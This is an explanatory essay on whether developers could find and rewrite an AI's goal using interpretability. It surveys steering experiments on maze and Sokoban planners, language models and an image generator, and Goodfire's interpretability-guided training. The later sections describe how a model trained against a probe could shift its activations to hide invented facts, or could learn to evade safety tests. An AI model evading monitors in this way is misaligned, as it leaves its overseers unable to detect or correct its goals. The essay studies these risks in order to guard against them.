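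Another commenter offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search relies on specialised heuristics for judging which moves lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be no help. The commenter expected an AI with a rewritten goal to lose out to AIs still pursuing the goals they were trained on. Wentworth replied that such specialised systems wouldn't be general AIs, which he thinks pose most of the risk. That answers the chess example better than the general worry, since a general AI could still be much better at some goals than at others.

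### Whether there is a search to find

Wentworth's best example of a general search is a person. A colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people on two days' notice, moderate online debates and ship books abroad by Christmas. Nobody trained him separately for each task. Wentworth also argues that training favours compact programs, and one routine that accepts any destination takes less space than a separate routine for each. For example, a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find a route to San Francisco first.

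Shah thought this unlikely to describe the systems that matter. It is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he thought researchers knew too little about intelligence to be confident in the claim. *Searching for Search* adds that researchers lack a clear idea of what "search" covers, because the range of possible algorithms is much wider than the familiar examples suggest. An interpretability tool might therefore miss a search, or a researcher might mistake something else for one.

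If a search calls itself on smaller problems, overwriting every goal it receives would prevent the planner from aiming for San Francisco on the way to Seattle. Wentworth would change only the "outermost call", the one that sets the overall goal. Shah agreed that this might work for an AI built that way, though he still expected search to play a smaller role in practice.

Wentworth points out that an AI without a general search might not be very dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous capabilities require such a search, and he and Shah partly disagree about whether they do. Shah also prefers methods that benefit from imperfect tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that the other's neurons for making pathogens are active. Knowing about a few neurons would help the judge, but it wouldn't be enough to retarget a search.

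### Redirecting plans in trained networks

An early experiment used a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, identified 11 channels (grids of activations) that tracked the cheese, and edited them to send the agent elsewhere. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the agent's probability of following the path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network were evidently still directing the agent to the real cheese.

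Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The network had learned from rewards, with no built-in model of how the game works. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would later enter it or push a box off it. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes, which improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

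The team then tried to change the agent's plans. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction to those at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after this change, and how often it did so when the team added random vectors of similar size instead.

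| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave very uneven results, but the probe vectors clearly did better. This is causal evidence that the network uses the plan the probes detect. However, the agent was still pushing every box onto a target, so the experiment changed its route but not its goal. The experiment also steered activations rather than editing weights.

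*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network plans, based on its weights. Some channels store the planned moves directly. Small grids of weights called kernels extend the routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase the dead end. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

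Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that pursues a goal through its own internal planning. Their evidence supports Wentworth's claim that training can produce a search, but the search they found is far from general. It can work with new target squares in every level, but its kernels are built around pushing boxes along paths. It has no obvious place for a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

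Part of the network's apparent goal is a preference for short routes, but it stores no such preference for an editor to overwrite. Its training penalised every extra step, and it normally takes the shortest route, but its channels don't record a route's length. Short routes usually win because the kernels finish connecting them first. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing, it chose the longer one.

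The team did make one successful weight edit. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain its plans by 1.2 let it solve one type of level at up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously managed only 15 by 15, and another at 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and the surrounding activations became chaotic. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked.)

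Language models may handle goals quite differently. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave models multi-part coding problems and found that a few attention heads encoded which part the model would do next. When they copied this encoding into the model's processing of a problem in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation in different code. The encoding therefore represents the operation rather than particular words.

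The model's apparent goal slot may hold only the next step. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently rereads the task description, compares it with the work so far, and does whatever remains. If so, an edit to the current step might be lost the next time the model reread the description. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid. The model's activations contained longer plans before it reasoned and focused more on the next action afterwards. Irrelevant objects that resembled goals could also influence its behaviour.

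None of these experiments replaced a lasting goal in a general-purpose model, but they suggest that such an edit could leave old habits and heuristics in place, much as fact edits often leave related beliefs unchanged. Self-repair in later layers might also cancel some of the edit's effect.

### Whether the concept survives optimisation

Even a perfect edit would make the AI pursue its own concept of the target, which may be accurate only in familiar situations. One commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that concepts can run into edge cases, both as an AI learns new things and as it considers unusual plans. Searching for the highest-scoring plan makes this worse because the search can find plans that score highly by mistake.

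Suppose an AI's concept of what the user intends misjudges one plan in 1,000, and always gives that plan a top score. If the AI compares 10 random plans, there is about a 1% chance that they include a misjudged one. If it compares 10,000, they almost certainly include one, and the AI will probably choose it. The concept is equally accurate in both cases, but a stronger search is more likely to find and select a plan that the concept misjudges. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values", and accepts that the target may stop being coherent if the AI's understanding of the world changes.

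### Turning off the lamps

The most encouraging example of finding a concept and controlling it comes from image generation. AI safety researcher Sam Marks described it in *Turning off lights with model editing* (2023), based on a story that computer scientist David Bau tells in talks. Bau's group wanted pictures of bedrooms with unlit lamps but couldn't get them by prompting popular image generators. Marks tried three prompts on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and got one borderline success, in which the whole room was dark. Captions apparently seldom mention that a lamp is off, so the training data had few examples linking those words to pictures of unlit lamps.

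Bau's group instead found a neuron that controlled the lamps in a different kind of generator, which makes bedroom pictures from random numbers and takes no prompt. *Local Relighting of Real Scenes* (Cui, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The team generated 12 bedrooms, chose one in which a lamp lit a wall, and marked the patch of reflected light. They then set each of the network's 5,120 style channels to zero in turn and measured how much the marked pixels changed. The channel with the largest effect also controlled the lamps in other bedrooms.

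One labelled picture was therefore enough to find a useful control, which is strong evidence that networks can have concepts people recognise. The team set the channel's value while the network ran and didn't edit its weights, but a developer could get the same result by replacing the weights that compute the channel with a constant. The experiment provides no evidence about search, because the generator doesn't plan.

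Turning the control up brightened the lamps realistically, but turning it down far enough often put an unnatural dark patch over them. Marks adds that the group found about 20 other neurons for subtler lighting effects, and that light reflected from the walls could remain after the lamp itself had dimmed. The image was then visually incoherent, because a lamp that was off still appeared to light the room.

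Marks also notes that the group found no neuron for a single lamp in a room with two. Cui and colleagues therefore changed the channel only in the part of the image around one lamp. To turn lights off convincingly, they used the channel to brighten generated pictures of rooms, then trained a second model to turn each bright picture back into the original. This model removed reflections more cleanly, though it still left some, such as the light from a torch on a table.

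Marks saw no clear advantage in editing over fine-tuning. He expected fine-tuning would also have worked, though as far as he knew nobody had tried it. He speculated that editing might help when people can't judge a model's outputs reliably. If human reviewers reward a model for good economics papers, it may learn to be persuasive as well as accurate. An editor who could separate the mechanisms behind the two might strengthen only accuracy. Marks didn't find this argument especially compelling, and such an edit would require much better interpretability than finding a lamp does.

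### Guiding training with interpretability

Cui and colleagues used what they had found inside one network to train another. Developers could also use interpretability to guide the training of the model they are inspecting. As a fallback for Wentworth's proposal, one commenter suggested that if developers can read an AI's goal but can't rewrite it, they could restart training whenever they see the wrong goal.

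Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a more detailed version, which the company calls intentional design. The aim is to look at what a model would learn from each training example and let it learn only part of that. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, and much of its evidence comes from its own work.

Suppose a model trains on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. It will get better at mathematics and also start talking like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates, for each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds,

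a = average of f(d·g) over all the tokens,

where f is how active the feature is, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how changing the activations would affect the training error. The result estimates how strongly the example bears on that feature. The developer can then keep the mathematics and leave out the pirate talk.

Removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because training on the examples still rewards pirate talk and the model learns to produce it another way. Goodfire's rule is to avoid fighting gradient descent. Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection, but its essay doesn't describe one in detail. Preventative steering, one of the methods the essay cites as inspiration, weakened refusals in some experiments, so such methods can have side effects.

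Unlike rewriting a finished model's goal, guided training lets the rest of the network adapt. The route planner with the outdated heuristic would learn a better one if it practised driving to the hospital. However, this approach requires more training and gives the developer less direct control over the result.

The main worry is that training against an internal measure can make the measure unreliable. Suppose a probe detects invented facts by reading the first of two activations, and the model's activations are (2, 0) when it invents one. If training penalises the probe's score, the model could learn to use (0, 2) instead. The score would fall from 2 to 0, but the model would still be inventing facts. Restarting training until a tool finds an acceptable goal carries a similar risk, because this could select a model whose real goal the tool can't detect.

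Goodfire reports a way around this for hallucinations. It runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model and uses the scores to reward the model in training. The model in training can't improve its score by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never reads them. It has to change its text, though its new text might still mislead the frozen copy. According to Goodfire, the method reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model. This is promising for one behaviour, but hallucinations are easier to check from outside the model than a hidden goal is.

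Using interpretability in training could also make it less useful as an independent safety test before release. Goodfire suggests using faster tools during training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for the test. It calls this and other solutions hypothetical, and accepts that the separation has limits. Many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade the training tools might evade the test too.
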